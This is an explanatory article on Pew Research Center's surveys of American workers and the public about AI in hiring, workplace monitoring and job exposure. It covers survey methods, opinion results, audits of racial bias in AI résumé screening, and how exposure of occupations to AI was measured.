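# Pew Research Center's Surveys of Workers, AI Exposure and Hiring

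## How Pew produced the three reports

Pew Research Center is a nonpartisan American research organization that polls the public and analyzes demographic and economic data. According to Pew Research Center's *Our Funding*, the center is a nonprofit subsidiary of The Pew Charitable Trusts, which provides most of its money, and the center takes no policy positions. Between April 2023 and February 2025 it published three reports on artificial intelligence (AI) at work.

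The three reports measure different things. Rainie, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *AI in Hiring and Evaluating Workers*, asked the American public what it thinks of employers who use AI to choose, watch and judge their staff. Kochhar (2023), in the economic report *Which U.S. Workers Are More Exposed to AI on Their Jobs?*, estimated which jobs consist largely of activities that AI could take over or help with, and who holds those jobs. Lin and Parker (2025), in *U.S. Workers Are More Worried Than Hopeful About Future AI Use*, asked only people with jobs for their opinions and what they already do with AI.

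| Release | Authors | Data | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Rainie and colleagues | Survey of 11,004 adults, December 12–18, 2022 | Public views of AI in hiring, monitoring and evaluation |
| July 2023 | Kochhar | Government data on occupations and employment, plus the December 2022 survey | Exposure of jobs to AI |
| February 2025 | Lin and Parker | Survey of 5,273 employed adults, October 7–13, 2024 | Workers' feelings about AI and their use of it |

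The three reports draw on two surveys. The December 2022 survey was the basis for all of the April 2023 report and one chapter of the July 2023 report. Its interviews began about two weeks after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, so respondents had not lived through months of argument about it. Readers could miss this because both 2023 reports open with ChatGPT.

The cover of the February 2025 PDF gives the release date as "February 25, 2024". The year is a misprint for 2025, since the interviews took place in October 2024.

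The two surveys also cover different people. In December 2022 Pew surveyed adults in general, of whom 60% were working for pay and 21% had retired. In October 2024 it surveyed only workers. A difference between a 2023 figure and a 2025 figure may therefore come from who answered rather than from a change of opinion. Kochhar partly avoids this problem by using only the answers of the 6,497 employed people in the 2022 sample.

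### The American Trends Panel

Pew conducted both surveys using its American Trends Panel, a standing group of roughly 10,000 adults who have agreed to take surveys regularly.

Pew recruits from the US Postal Service's list of residential addresses, which covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population. It writes to a random sample of households on the list. The adult with the next birthday completes a first survey, which ends with an invitation to join the panel. The birthday rule keeps the choice random within the household too. According to Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel*, nobody can volunteer for the panel. This separates it from the many online polls that anyone may join, and it justifies the error calculations below, which assume that Pew chose people at random.

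Pew began recruiting panelists by address in 2018. Before that it dialed random telephone numbers, and 2,819 of the 12,448 active panelists in December 2022 (23%) had joined that way. Pew's usual one-line description of the panel as recruited by random sampling of addresses is therefore slightly inaccurate for the 2022 survey.

Members receive $5 to $20 for each survey. In December 2022, all of them answered online, and Pew gave a tablet and an internet connection to those who had none at home. Since mid-2024, new members have been able to answer an interviewer by telephone instead. In the 2024 survey, 61 of the 5,395 workers did so.

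Pew invited all 12,448 active panelists to take the December 2022 survey, and 11,004 completed it, a response rate of 88%. Pew threw out eight other interviews because of careless answering, such as leaving long runs of questions blank or always choosing the first option.

For the October 2024 survey, Pew invited the 6,490 panelists who had reported in July that they were working for pay. It asked about employment again, dropped the 456 who were no longer working, and completed 5,395 interviews. Lin and Parker then excluded 122 people, most or all of them workers with several jobs and no primary one, a group that makes up 3% of workers after weighting. The published results cover the remaining 5,273. The 6,490 figure is the number invited, although Pew's methodology for this survey refers to a "full sample of 6,490 respondents".

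A response rate of 88% or 90% sounds very high for a modern poll, and it describes only the last stage. People also drop out earlier: when the first letter or call comes, when Pew invites them to join, and during their years as members. Pew multiplies the stages together. For December 2022 the sum is

12% × 71% × 49% × 88% ≈ 4%,

where the four figures are the response to the recruitment surveys, the share of invited people who joined, the share of joiners still active, and the response to this particular survey. For October 2024 the result is 3%. Put differently, about 96 or 97 of every 100 people whom Pew originally tried to reach are missing from these results.

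A low rate biases the results only if the missing people would have answered differently from the people of similar age, education and so on who stayed. It also makes the results depend heavily on the weighting.

### Weighting

Weighting means counting some respondents more than others so that the sample matches the population. Pew needed to do this in its 2022 survey, where only 930 of the 11,004 respondents, or 8%, were under 30, compared with roughly a fifth of American adults. Without weighting, young adults' opinions would have counted for less than half as much as their share of the population warrants.

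Pew corrects this in stages. It first gives each panelist a base weight that reflects their chance of selection, so people from groups that Pew deliberately over-recruited count for less. It then adjusts the weights until the weighted sample matches outside benchmarks, mostly from large government surveys, on age, gender, education, race and ethnicity, region, years lived in the United States, voter registration, volunteering, party, religion and frequency of internet use. Finally, it trims the most extreme weights, at the 1st and 99th percentiles, so that no single respondent counts for too much.

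Frequency of internet use is a helpful item on that list because people who stay for years in a mostly online panel are probably more at ease with computers than others, which could distort the answers in a survey about AI. Weighting by internet use reduces this distortion, though it surely doesn't remove all of it. Occupation and industry are not on the list, so the sample could contain too many or too few programmers or truck drivers, for example, even though Pew also matched the balance of full-time and part-time workers in 2024.

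### Sampling error

Even a perfect random sample differs from the population by chance, and the margin of error estimates how large that difference is likely to be. A margin of 3 points "at the 95% confidence level" means that if Pew ran the same survey 100 times, about 95 of the results would fall within 3 points of the true figure.

For a simple random sample, in which everyone has the same chance of selection and counts equally, the margin for a share *p* among *n* people is

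1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

The formula gives its largest value at *p* = 50%, so pollsters normally publish the margin for 50%. For 11,004 people, it is 1.96 × √(0.25 / 11,004), or 0.9 percentage points. It is 1.3 points for the 5,273 workers surveyed in 2024 and about 5 points for the 371 Asian adults in the 2022 sample. If 7% of the 11,004 choose an answer, the margin for that answer is 0.5 points.

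Pew's published margins are all larger than this:

| Group | People | Margin for a simple random sample | Pew's published margin | Simple random sample with the same precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults, 2022 | 11,004 | 0.9 | 1.4 | about 4,900 |
| Black adults, 2022 | 1,447 | 2.6 | 3.9 | about 630 |
| Adults under 30, 2022 | 930 | 3.2 | 4.3 | about 520 |
| Asian adults, 2022 | 371 | 5.1 | 7.0 | about 200 |
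| Employed adults, 2024 | 5,273 | 1.3 | 1.7 | about 3,300 |

Weighting makes the results less precise. When some people count double or triple, the result depends more heavily on fewer individuals, and chance differences in their opinions cancel out less well. Statisticians call the resulting increase in variance the design effect. A common approximation is *n* times the sum of the squared weights, divided by the square of the sum of the weights. In 2022, for example, the sample had too few young adults. To bring 930 people up to a fifth of the sample, each must count about 2.4 times, and everyone else about 0.87 times. These weights give a design effect of about 1.17, so this correction alone makes 11,004 interviews only as precise as about 9,400 unweighted ones. All of Pew's corrections together reduce that number to about 4,900 (the last column of the table, worked back from Pew's rounded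 margins). The loss is worth accepting, because unweighted results would look more precise but would underrepresent young adults.

The margin of error is larger for the difference between two figures than for either figure alone, as Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error* shows with election polls. For two separate groups, the margin on the difference is the square root of the sum of the squared margins. In the 2022 survey, the margin was 1.7 points for White adults and 7.0 points for Asian adults, which gives 7.2 points for the difference, so a five-point gap between them on an evenly divided question could easily be chance. Pew also warns that the Asian sample, which consists mainly of English speakers, may not represent Asian adults as a whole, and the margin of error does not account for this.

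The margin of error covers only random sampling error, not the effects of question wording, question order or the missing 96%.

### Bases and filter questions

Every percentage is a share of a particular group of people, called its base. Mistaking one base for another is probably the easiest way to misquote these reports.

In the 2022 survey, for example, Rainie and colleagues asked everyone whether racial or ethnic bias is a problem in how employers evaluate workers' performance, and 74% said it is. They asked only those people whether the problem would get better or worse if employers used AI more, and 46% of them said better. The share of all adults who see a problem and expect AI to ease it is therefore about a third (46% of 74%), not 46%.

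A filter question determines who gets later questions. On a new subject, the most common filter asks whether people have heard of it, and the two surveys differ on this point. In December 2022 Pew asked how much people had heard about AI in hiring, and 61% answered "nothing at all". Pew still asked them for their opinions. Everyone had first read a short introduction, which mentioned that some employers use AI "even to do jobs humans used to do".

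In October 2024, Pew did not ask workers who had heard nothing about AI in the workplace any further questions about it. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 157 October 2024 Final Topline* (2025), which lists every question with its results, gives many results both as a share of the workers who were asked and as a share of all workers. Among the 4,538 workers who had heard at least a little, 62% felt worried about the future use of AI at work. The figure for all workers is 52%, because it counts the 17% who had heard nothing and were not asked.

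Neither design is clearly better. Asking everyone collects some opinions formed on the spot from a two-sentence introduction. Filtering excludes those opinions but groups unaware respondents with people who considered the question and said no. Comparing a 2022 percentage with a 2024 percentage therefore requires checking which design produced each.

People who serve on a standing panel for years may start to notice the subjects that pollsters raise, which survey researchers call panel conditioning. Pew Research Center reports that most studies, including one of its own, find no serious damage to the data. That may well be right for most questions, but any problem would probably appear first in "have you heard of this?" questions, since some panelists may have heard of AI at work partly from Pew.

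### Government data and the meaning of exposure

Kochhar's main estimates do not depend on the panel at all. They come from two government sources, which he joined together.

O*NET, the Occupational Information Network, is a US Department of Labor database that describes about 900 occupations. It lists 41 general work activities, such as "getting information" or "handling and moving objects", and rates how important each one is in each occupation, from 1 (not important) to 5 (extremely important). Working with computers rates 4.72 for mechanical drafters, who prepare working diagrams of machinery. According to the methodology chapter of Pew Research Center's *Which U.S. Workers Are More Exposed to AI on Their Jobs?*, the ratings draw on trained job analysts and on surveys of people who do the jobs. The ratings don't measure how well a machine could do each activity, so Pew's own staff judged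 that.

O*NET has no figures on how many people work in an occupation or what they earn, so Kochhar took these from the Current Population Survey, combining all twelve months of 2022. The Census Bureau and the Bureau of Labor Statistics conduct this survey every month in about 60,000 households, and it produces the official unemployment rate. It records employment for civilians aged 16 and over, so his "workers" include 16- and 17-year-olds, whom Pew's panel excludes. It records earnings for only about a quarter of the sample, none of them self-employed. His figures by race and ethnicity also come from this survey, so the panel's sample of 371 Asian adults does not affect them.

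Kochhar defines exposure as the likelihood that the activities of a job "may be replaced or aided by artificial intelligence". He ranked occupations by the relative importance of the activities he and his colleagues judged open to AI, and called the top quarter the most exposed. Because the definition covers both replacement and aid, a bookkeeper whose work AI takes over has the same exposure as one whom AI makes twice as productive. Kochhar says he makes no determination about jobs lost or gained, and he also leaves out robots. He and his colleagues considered what AI could do "at this time", meaning in 2023, since the report came out that July.

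## What Americans think of AI in hiring, firing and monitoring

In the December 2022 survey, Rainie and colleagues asked whether people favor or oppose thirteen ways employers could use AI. For eleven of them, more people were opposed than in favor. The exceptions were monitoring how employees drive on company trips and taking attendance by face recognition.

| Employers' use of AI (% of US adults) | Oppose | Favor | Not sure |
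|---|---|---|---|
| Making the final hiring decision | 71 | 7 | 22 |
| Analyzing facial expressions by face recognition | 70 | 9 | about 20 |
| Tracking workers' movements | 61 | 15 | 23 |
| Tracking when office workers are at their desks | 56 | 20 | 24 |
| Deciding whom to fire | 55 | 14 | 29 |
| Tracking breaks by face recognition | 52 | 25 | about 20 |
| Recording what people do on work computers | 51 | 27 | 22 |
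| Deciding whom to promote | 47 | 22 | 30 |
| Reviewing job applications | 41 | 28 | 30 |
| Evaluating how well people do their jobs | 39 | 31 | 29 |
| Analyzing how retail workers deal with customers | 37 | 34 | 28 |
| Taking attendance by face recognition | 35 | 45 | about 20 |
| Monitoring driving on company trips | 34 | 43 | 23 |

### Decisions about people

Americans object most to AI making the final hiring decision, which 71% oppose and 7% favor. They are far more divided about AI reviewing applications. Rainie and colleagues connect this with a theme in Pew's earlier work, that people are uncomfortable letting a computer program make a final decision.

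Most Americans oppose using AI to help decide whom to fire, even when a manager could make the final decision. Pew asked about employers deciding whether to fire someone using performance information that AI had collected and analyzed, and 55% opposed it. When Pew asked about using AI in the same way for promotions, 47% opposed it. The eight-point gap presumably reflects the stakes, since a misjudgment harms a worker more when it leads to dismissal than when it delays a promotion.

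Upper-income adults are more likely than lower-income adults to favor AI reviewing job applications (38% vs. 20%) and to oppose AI making the final hiring decision (79% vs. 62%). Both gaps are partly explained by fewer upper-income adults being unsure about these uses.

### Monitoring

Americans' opposition to face recognition at work depends on its purpose, rising from 35% for tracking attendance to 52% for tracking breaks and 70% for analyzing facial expressions. Doubts about accuracy probably contribute to this opposition. Most (73%) think the technology would misinterpret workers' expressions, about half think it would mistake one worker for another, and about half think it would recognize some skin tones better than others.

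Pew also asked what would happen if employers used AI to collect and analyze information on how people do their jobs. Some 81% expect workers to feel inappropriately watched, including 52% who say this would definitely happen, and 66% expect employers to misuse the information. Fewer expect benefits, such as better workplace security (49%) or less inappropriate behavior (46%).

People with jobs oppose monitoring more than people without them. Among full-time workers, 68% oppose tracking workers' movements, compared with 60% of part-time workers and 54% of adults who aren't working. The figures for all adults therefore understate opposition among the people employers would monitor. Among adults under 30, 64% oppose recording what people do on their work computers, compared with 38% of those 65 and older, but many in the older group have retired, so the effects of age and employment are hard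 to separate.

### Applying for a job where AI helps decide

Two-thirds of adults (66%) said they would not want to apply to a company where AI helps decide whom to hire, and 32% said they would. In a 2017 Pew survey, a large majority also did not want to apply for jobs where a computer program made hiring decisions. The two surveys worded the question differently, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

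The 66% is much higher than the 41% who oppose AI reviewing applications. One reason may be that helping to make hiring decisions covers more than reviewing applications. Another possible reason is that this question apparently had no "not sure" option, since the two answers add up to 98%, so people without a firm opinion had to choose one. The question also asked what people want, which may differ from what they would do. A woman in her 20s who would apply explained, "Because I need a job if I am applying."

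Pew then asked people to explain their main reason in their own words. Among those who would not want to apply, 44% said that AI would miss the human side of an applicant or that they prefer a human. Another 10% described flawed design, such as software that discards anyone without the right keywords, and 3% mentioned bias or discrimination. Among those who would want to apply, 28% said AI could be more objective or fair, 14% said its use would not stop them or did not matter, and 9% thought it would be thorough and accurate.

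When the responses are converted to shares of all adults, about 9% gave fairness as a reason to apply for a job where AI helps make hiring decisions, and about 2% gave bias as a reason not to. People who dislike the idea mostly worry that AI would overlook something about them.

### Equal treatment and hidden potential

The same worry appears in four questions that compared AI with human recruiters:

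| Task (% of US adults) | AI better | AI worse | About the same | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treating all applicants in the same way | 47 | 15 | 14 | 23 |
| Identifying well-qualified applicants | 27 | 23 | 26 | 23 |
| Seeing potential in applicants who don't fit the job description | 17 | 44 | 14 | 25 |
| Working out who would get on with co-workers | 13 | 43 | 16 | 28 |

The first and third rows are consistent because equal treatment and good judgment are different things. A program that rejects every applicant without a college degree treats all applicants the same way, but it misses the talented people who don't have one. A recruiter who can make exceptions may find some of those people, but can also use that freedom to favor friends or people of a similar background.

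At least 8% of college graduates must hold both views, because 56% say AI would be better at treating people equally and 52% say it would be worse at seeing potential, which adds up to 108%. The real overlap is probably much larger. Among Americans overall, the 47% and the 44% could be entirely different people, so the national figures don't show that anyone holds both views.

Later evidence is relevant to the second row, where the public is evenly split. *Better Together* (2025) describes two experiments in which finalists chosen with information from AI interviews passed their final interviews about 20 percentage points more often than finalists chosen from résumés. Some of that gain may come from interviewing candidates at all, with or without AI, because an interview reveals things that a résumé doesn't.

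### Racial bias

Pew asked about racial bias in hiring in the same two steps it used for performance evaluations. Some 79% of adults called it a problem (37% a major one, 42% a minor one). Of these, 53% said the problem would get better if employers used AI more in hiring, 13% said it would get worse and 32% said it would stay about the same. Those who expected improvement are therefore about 42% of all adults, and those who expected the problem to get worse are about 10%.

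The choice of base also affects the comparison between Black and White adults:

| | Black adults | White adults |
|---|---|---|
| Call racial bias in hiring a problem | 90% | 76% |
| Call it a major problem | 64% | 30% |
| Of those who see a problem: expect AI to improve it | 47% | 54% |
| Of those who see a problem: expect AI to worsen it | 20% | 12% |
| Of the whole group: see a problem and expect AI to improve it | about 42% | about 41% |
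| Of the whole group: see a problem and expect AI to worsen it | about 18% | about 9% |

Among people who see a problem, Black adults are less hopeful than White adults. But more Black adults see a problem, so as a share of everyone in each group, optimists are equally common and pessimists are about twice as common among Black adults. The last two rows show these shares, calculated from the other rows.

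### How firm the answers are

Most people were giving opinions on something new to them. Of those surveyed, 61% had heard nothing about AI in hiring, 32% had heard a little and 7% had heard a lot. Even among people who had applied for a job in the past year, only half had heard anything.

| Heard about AI in hiring | Favor AI reviewing applications | Oppose | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing at all | 21% | 41% | 37% |
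| A little | 37% | 42% | 21% |
| A lot | 43% | 44% | 13% |

Support doubles from the top row to the bottom row, while opposition hardly changes. The survey can't show whether people come to accept AI screening as they learn about it, because it compares different people at one moment. For example, college graduates and Asian adults are more likely to have heard of AI in hiring, and Asian adults are more likely to favor AI review, whatever they have heard. People who already like technology may also read more about it. The rise from 21% to 37% is much too large to be chance, but the rise from 37% to 43% is roughly as large as its margin of error, because only about 770 respondents (7%) had heard a lot.

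Opposition to AI making the final decision looks firmer. Among people who had heard a lot, 72% oppose it and 18% favor it.

Expectations about bias seem to depend partly on a general attitude to AI, and respondents who had never heard of these tools would have had little else to base an answer on. Among people who see racial bias in performance evaluations, about 70% of those who favor using AI for promotions think it would reduce the bias, compared with 34% of those who oppose using it.

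### Are AI hiring tools less biased?

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) partly tests the public's optimism by using 14 large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, as résumé screeners. For about 6,000 real US job postings, the researchers created pairs of fictitious applicants who were identical except for a typically Black or typically White name. Each model had to say yes or no to giving each applicant a phone interview. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, said yes to White names 2.1 percentage points more often. That gap is slightly larger than the 1.6 points that the economists Kline, Rose and Walters found when they sent fictitious applications to 108 large employers. Of the 13 models released since 2024, nine favored Black names, by up to 3 points, and four showed no clear gap.

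In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested five recent models and found no name-based gap that remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The advantage of being listed first among the candidates was at least as large as any racial or gender effect they measured. The models nearly always identified an obvious bias test as one, so Vohra and Ravikiran disguised some of their tests by varying the quality of the applications.

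These results support the optimists, with two reservations. A preference for Black names is also unequal treatment, as Gao and colleagues point out. Averages can also hide opposite effects. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that An and colleagues audited over 360,000 résumés and found that leading models lowered scores for Black men and raised them for Black women.

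Both audits also tested language models on their own, not the finished products that employers usually buy. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), Bommasani, Bana and colleagues obtained the records of one vendor, pymetrics, which scored applicants on how they played online games. The records cover 4.2 million real applications between 2018 and 2022, so they show what happened to applicants but provide little evidence about today's language models.

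Under the "four-fifths rule", US regulators may suspect discrimination if a group's selection rate is less than 80% of the most successful group's rate and the gap is statistically significant. Across all jobs, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes. When Bommasani and colleagues checked each position separately, 10.6% of positions with enough data failed the test for Black applicants. About a quarter of Black applicants' applications went to those positions.

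They also found that different employers who use the same vendor tend to reject the same people, a drawback of the consistency that 47% of Americans expect from AI. Of applicants who tried for ten positions, 4% were not recommended for any, more than would be expected if each decision were independent. Human recruiters who each judge in their own inconsistent way at least give an applicant several separate chances.

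The leading US court case on AI hiring tools, *Mobley v. Workday*, is still undecided on its merits. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in 2023. He alleges that employers using its platform rejected him for more than 100 jobs, often within minutes (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). On June 22, 2026, Judge Rita Lin refused to dismiss most of the recent additions to the lawsuit (Claims Journal, 2026, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*). One of these is a claim that the software screens people out using signs of disability, such as gaps in their employment history. The judge dismissed a claim on behalf of Asian American applicants on procedural grounds, but claims of discrimination against Black applicants, women and people over 40 continue. Workday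 denies the claims.

Workday also says that its tools do not make hiring decisions. Pew's survey similarly distinguishes reviewing applications from making the final decision, and the public cares a great deal about the difference. But it may mean little to a rejected applicant when the review is in effect the final decision for everyone who fails it. Bommasani and colleagues report that pymetrics did not recommend about 42% of applications, and that employers typically rejected those applicants, probably without a person considering them.

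### Keeping the final decision with a person

Pew's recent work on healthcare shows the same wish for human control. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) surveyed 3,488 adults in June 2026. Of these, 52% would accept AI translating for patients if a human did a final review, and another 26% would accept it working alone. For decisions on insurance claims, only 5% would accept AI alone, and 46% want it to have no part. The 2022 hiring questions did not offer human review as a separate answer, so some of the 41% who opposed AI reviewing applications might have accepted it on that condition.

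The healthcare survey found that overall views on whether AI will improve patients' health have barely changed since 2022, but the share of adults under 30 who expect it to make health outcomes worse rose from 29% to 45%. Among Black adults, that share rose by 12 percentage points. Opinions on AI in hiring could have shifted in the same groups, though evidence about medicine can't establish that.

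A human decision protects applicants from biased software only if the human is willing to disagree with it. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* summarizes an experiment by Wilson and colleagues in which 528 people screened résumés with help from a simulated AI that preferred some races to others. The participants followed its recommendations up to 90% of the time. By contrast, *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) found that recruiters on a real platform who searched for candidates themselves produced lists that were fairer by gender than the AI's, and the more they deliberated, the fairer the lists were. But deliberation takes time, and recruiters may have little for each applicant when the average position draws about 2,400 applications, as it did in the pymetrics data.

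## How Pew rated jobs by their exposure to AI

For the July 2023 estimates, Kochhar and his colleagues first used their judgment of what AI could do to sort O*NET's 41 work activities into three groups by exposure to AI.

| Exposure | Activities | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| High | 16 | Getting information, analyzing data, making decisions, thinking creatively, working with computers, administrative work, working with the public, operating vehicles |
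| Medium | 16 | Selling, teaching, planning work, judging quality, giving advice, explaining information to others |
| Low | 9 | Physical activity, moving objects, repairing equipment, caring for people, coaching, resolving conflicts |

The analysts agreed quickly on clear cases, such as processing information (high exposure) and general physical activities (low exposure). For harder cases, they looked at the detailed tasks within an activity and decided whether AI could affect most of them. For example, "Performing for or working directly with the public" covers 14 tasks, from dancing to answering customers' questions. The analysts thought only auditioning, dancing and comic or dramatic performance had relatively low exposure, so they rated the whole activity high. That rating applies in every occupation, so the activity counts as high exposure for professional dancers as well as call center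 agents.

The ratings are opinions from 2023, and some would probably be different now. For example, giving advice and explaining information are in the medium group, although people now use chatbots for both.

### From activities to a ranking

For each of 873 occupations, Kochhar averaged the importance ratings within each group. If *L*, *M* and *H* are the averages for low-, medium- and high-exposure activities, the relative importance of the high-exposure activities is

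*H* / (*L* + *M* + *H*).

For mechanical drafters, the 16 high-exposure activities range from 4.72 for working with computers to 1.82 for monitoring and controlling resources, and average 3.28. The medium-exposure activities average 2.88 and the low-exposure ones 2.16. Dividing each average by the sum of the three, 8.32, gives relative weights of 0.39 (high), 0.35 (medium) and 0.26 (low).

One text box in the report gives the drafters' low-exposure average as 2.36. This is a misprint, since the three averages would then add up to 8.52. That figure is the high-exposure average for nannies, Kochhar's contrasting example. Nannies' low-exposure activities, such as caring for others, average 3.03, so their low-exposure average is higher than their high-exposure one, the reverse of the pattern for drafters.

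Dividing by the sum is necessary because the high-exposure activities have an average rating of at least 3, or "important", in 77% of the occupations, so the raw averages would not separate jobs very well. But suppose one job has averages of 4 for low-, medium- and high-exposure activities, and another has averages of 2, 2 and 2.6. The first has a relative weight of 0.33 and the second 0.39, so the second ranks as more exposed, even though high-exposure activities matter much less in it. The ranking shows which activities a job emphasizes, but it is a poor measure of how much of the job AI could do.

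Kochhar then ranked the occupations twice, once by the relative weight of their high-exposure activities and once by that of their low-exposure activities. The top quarter of the first ranking became the most exposed jobs, and the top quarter of the second became the least exposed, with about 218 occupations in each group. Because the rankings are separate, a job can be in both groups. One job, servicing and repairing coin, vending and amusement machines, has weights of 0.36 for high-exposure activities and 0.34 for low-exposure ones, and Kochhar left it on both lists.

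Small differences in weight separate the most exposed jobs from the rest. A weight of 0.36 was enough to put a job among the most exposed, while a job that emphasized all three groups of activities equally would score 0.33. Moving a few activities from one group to another could therefore move many occupations into or out of the most exposed category.

To find out who does these jobs, Kochhar matched them to the Current Population Survey, which uses broader job categories. He averaged the ratings of related occupations, such as "financial managers" and "treasurers and controllers", and in the last step gave more weight to occupations that employ more people. This left 485 occupations. He ranked them again in the same two ways, which put about 120 in the top quarter of each ranking.

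### Who holds the most exposed jobs

In 2022, 19% of American workers had one of the most exposed jobs and 23% had one of the least exposed. The rest were in between.

| Workers | In most exposed jobs | In least exposed jobs | Hourly pay, most exposed | Hourly pay, least exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 19% | 23% | $33 | $20 |
| Men | 17% | 24% | $39 | $21 |
| Women | 21% | 22% | $28 | $18 |
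| White | 20% | 19% | $34 | $21 |
| Black | 15% | 27% | $28 | $19 |
| Hispanic | 13% | 34% | $29 | $19 |
| Asian | 24% | 18% | $41 | $20 |
| No high school diploma | 3% | 50% | $19 | $17 |
| High school diploma only | 12% | 33% | $24 | $20 |
| Some college | 19% | 24% | $27 | $22 |
| Bachelor's degree or more | 27% | 7% | $41 | $26 |

Exposure differs most by education. Among workers aged 25 and over, college graduates are nine times as likely as those without a high school diploma to have one of the most exposed jobs. This reverses the pattern of earlier automation, which often replaced physical work in factories.

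In every group, the most exposed workers earned more than the least exposed. Men in the most exposed jobs also earned more than men with medium exposure ($39 an hour against $31), but women in the most exposed jobs earned slightly less than women with medium exposure ($28 against $29). A likely reason is that 40% of the most exposed women worked in five occupations, most of them administrative. The most exposed workers therefore include millions of office workers, not only highly paid professionals.

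Exposure also varied by industry. In professional, scientific and technical services, 52% of workers had one of the most exposed jobs, compared with 37% in finance, insurance and real estate.

Kochhar also found that analytical skills, such as mathematics and programming, matter more in jobs with more exposure. This result follows partly from the method, because the skill ratings come from the same database and the high-exposure group includes analyzing data and working with computers.

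### Why 19% is not the share of jobs AI can do

The size of the most exposed group depends on Kochhar's decision to define it as the top quarter of occupations. Those occupations employ fewer people than average, so the group includes 19% of workers rather than 25%. If he had chosen the top third, the share would have been larger even though AI's abilities were the same. If AI improved equally at all 41 activities, the ranking and the 19% would stay the same.

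In *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), Eloundou, Manning, Mishkin and Rock estimated that about one in five American workers could see an impact on at least half of their tasks. Kochhar calls his results "broadly consistent" with theirs, but the similarity between Pew's 19% and their "one in five" is a coincidence. Eloundou and colleagues asked whether a large language model could at least halve the time a task takes. Because that threshold is fixed, their estimate can rise as models improve.

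Kochhar's treatment of machines is also hard to interpret. He excluded robots and other AI-enabled machines that do physical work, but "operating vehicles, mechanized devices, or equipment" and "controlling machines and processes" count as high-exposure activities, even though a self-driving truck is close to being a robot. Jobs that involve a lot of driving or operating machines may therefore rank higher than they would in a study limited to software.

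Nor does the measure separate replacement from assistance, which can have opposite effects on employment.

Newer measures share some of these limits. In August 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) published its own categories, which combine five outside measures. According to BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026), three estimate what AI could do and two use records of what people do with the chatbots Claude and Copilot. BLS converted every score to a percentile rank, so its four categories, from low to very high, are also relative. The three theoretical measures assume AI is no more capable than it was in mid-2023.

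Employment can also grow in occupations with a very high exposure rating. According to the trade publication TechInformed, BLS put both web developers and customer service representatives among the 206 occupations in its top category. BLS projects that by 2035 employment will grow by nearly 4% for web developers and shrink by 5% for customer service representatives.

Rating jobs with AI still involves judgment. IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* describes how economists gave four AI models the same official task descriptions. The share of occupations rated as having "high direct exposure" ranged from 14% to 51%, depending on the model. When the economists linked the ratings to local employment data, even the conclusions about jobs reversed.

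Exposure is also an imperfect guide to who uses AI. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), Bick, Blandin and colleagues surveyed a nationally representative sample of workers and found that exposure scores explain some, but far from all, of the variation in use between occupations. In most occupations where some workers use generative AI, fewer than half do.

### Employment in exposed jobs since 2017

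Pew returned to the subject in October 2026 with a new measure and asked whether employment had changed differently in more exposed jobs, which the 2023 report had left open. Smith (2026), in *Men Are Experiencing More Job Growth Than Women in AI-Exposed Occupations*, compared average employment in 2017–19 with the average from January 2023 to June 2026, leaving out 2020–22.

The new score covers only generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. It reflects how much of an occupation's important work such AI could do or assist with, and runs from 0 to 3.5 across 480 occupations. Zero marks the least exposed occupation, which may still include some tasks that AI could help with. *Men see stronger job growth than women in AI-exposed occupations, Pew finds*, a news report from Fingerlakes1.com (2026), lists some of the scores:

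| Occupation | Score |
|---|---|
| Financial managers | 3.20 |
| Software developers | 3.10 |
| Accountants and auditors | 3.09 |
| Bank tellers | 1.64 |
| Home health aides | 1.14 |
| Carpenters | 0.80 |
| Construction laborers | 0.70 |

Each additional point of exposure was associated with 6.3% more employment growth for men and 0.2% more for women. These figures are slopes, not total growth in exposed jobs. Smith's model puts the change in men's employment at −4.9% for a score of 0 and +17.8% for a score of 3.5. These estimates are consistent with the 6.3% slope if the effect compounds (0.951 × 1.063^3.5 ≈ 1.178). For women, the model gives −0.1% and +0.5%, so they did better than men at the bottom of the scale and much worse at the top.

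The gap is widest among workers without a bachelor's degree:

| Education | Men, per point of exposure | Women, per point of exposure |
|---|---|---|
| High school diploma or less | +8.8% | −9.5% |
| Some college | +3.6% | −6.0% |
| Bachelor's degree or more | +0.8% | +0.7% |

Neither figure in the last row is statistically significant. The men's gains in the first two rows also involve relatively few people, so a large percentage increase may add few jobs. Adkins (2026) points out in *Women's jobs show greater vulnerability to AI than men's* that men without degrees mostly work in less exposed jobs such as truck driving and construction, while women without degrees more often work as secretaries, receptionists and customer service representatives.

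Women's employment fell with exposure in two of the three education groups, but their overall figure is slightly positive. The overall figures are not simple averages of the rows. Women's is probably positive because more women now have degrees and graduates tend to work in exposed occupations, so women's total employment in those occupations can stay level or rise even as fewer women without degrees work in them.

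None of this proves that AI caused the changes. The score measures what AI could do, and the analysis has no data on which employers adopted it. The baseline ends almost three years before ChatGPT appeared, so the change includes jobs gained or lost during the pandemic. Pew compared men and women within the same occupation, which rules out the simplest explanation of the overall gap, that they hold different jobs. But men and women with the same job title may still work in different industries or at different levels of seniority. Office technology was eliminating some jobs before generative AI. TechInformed notes that BLS attributes the expected decline of switchboard operators to automated phone systems.

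The occupations most exposed to AI grew in Pew's data. They would probably have shrunk if AI were already destroying jobs on a large scale, though particular groups could still have lost jobs.

### Young workers

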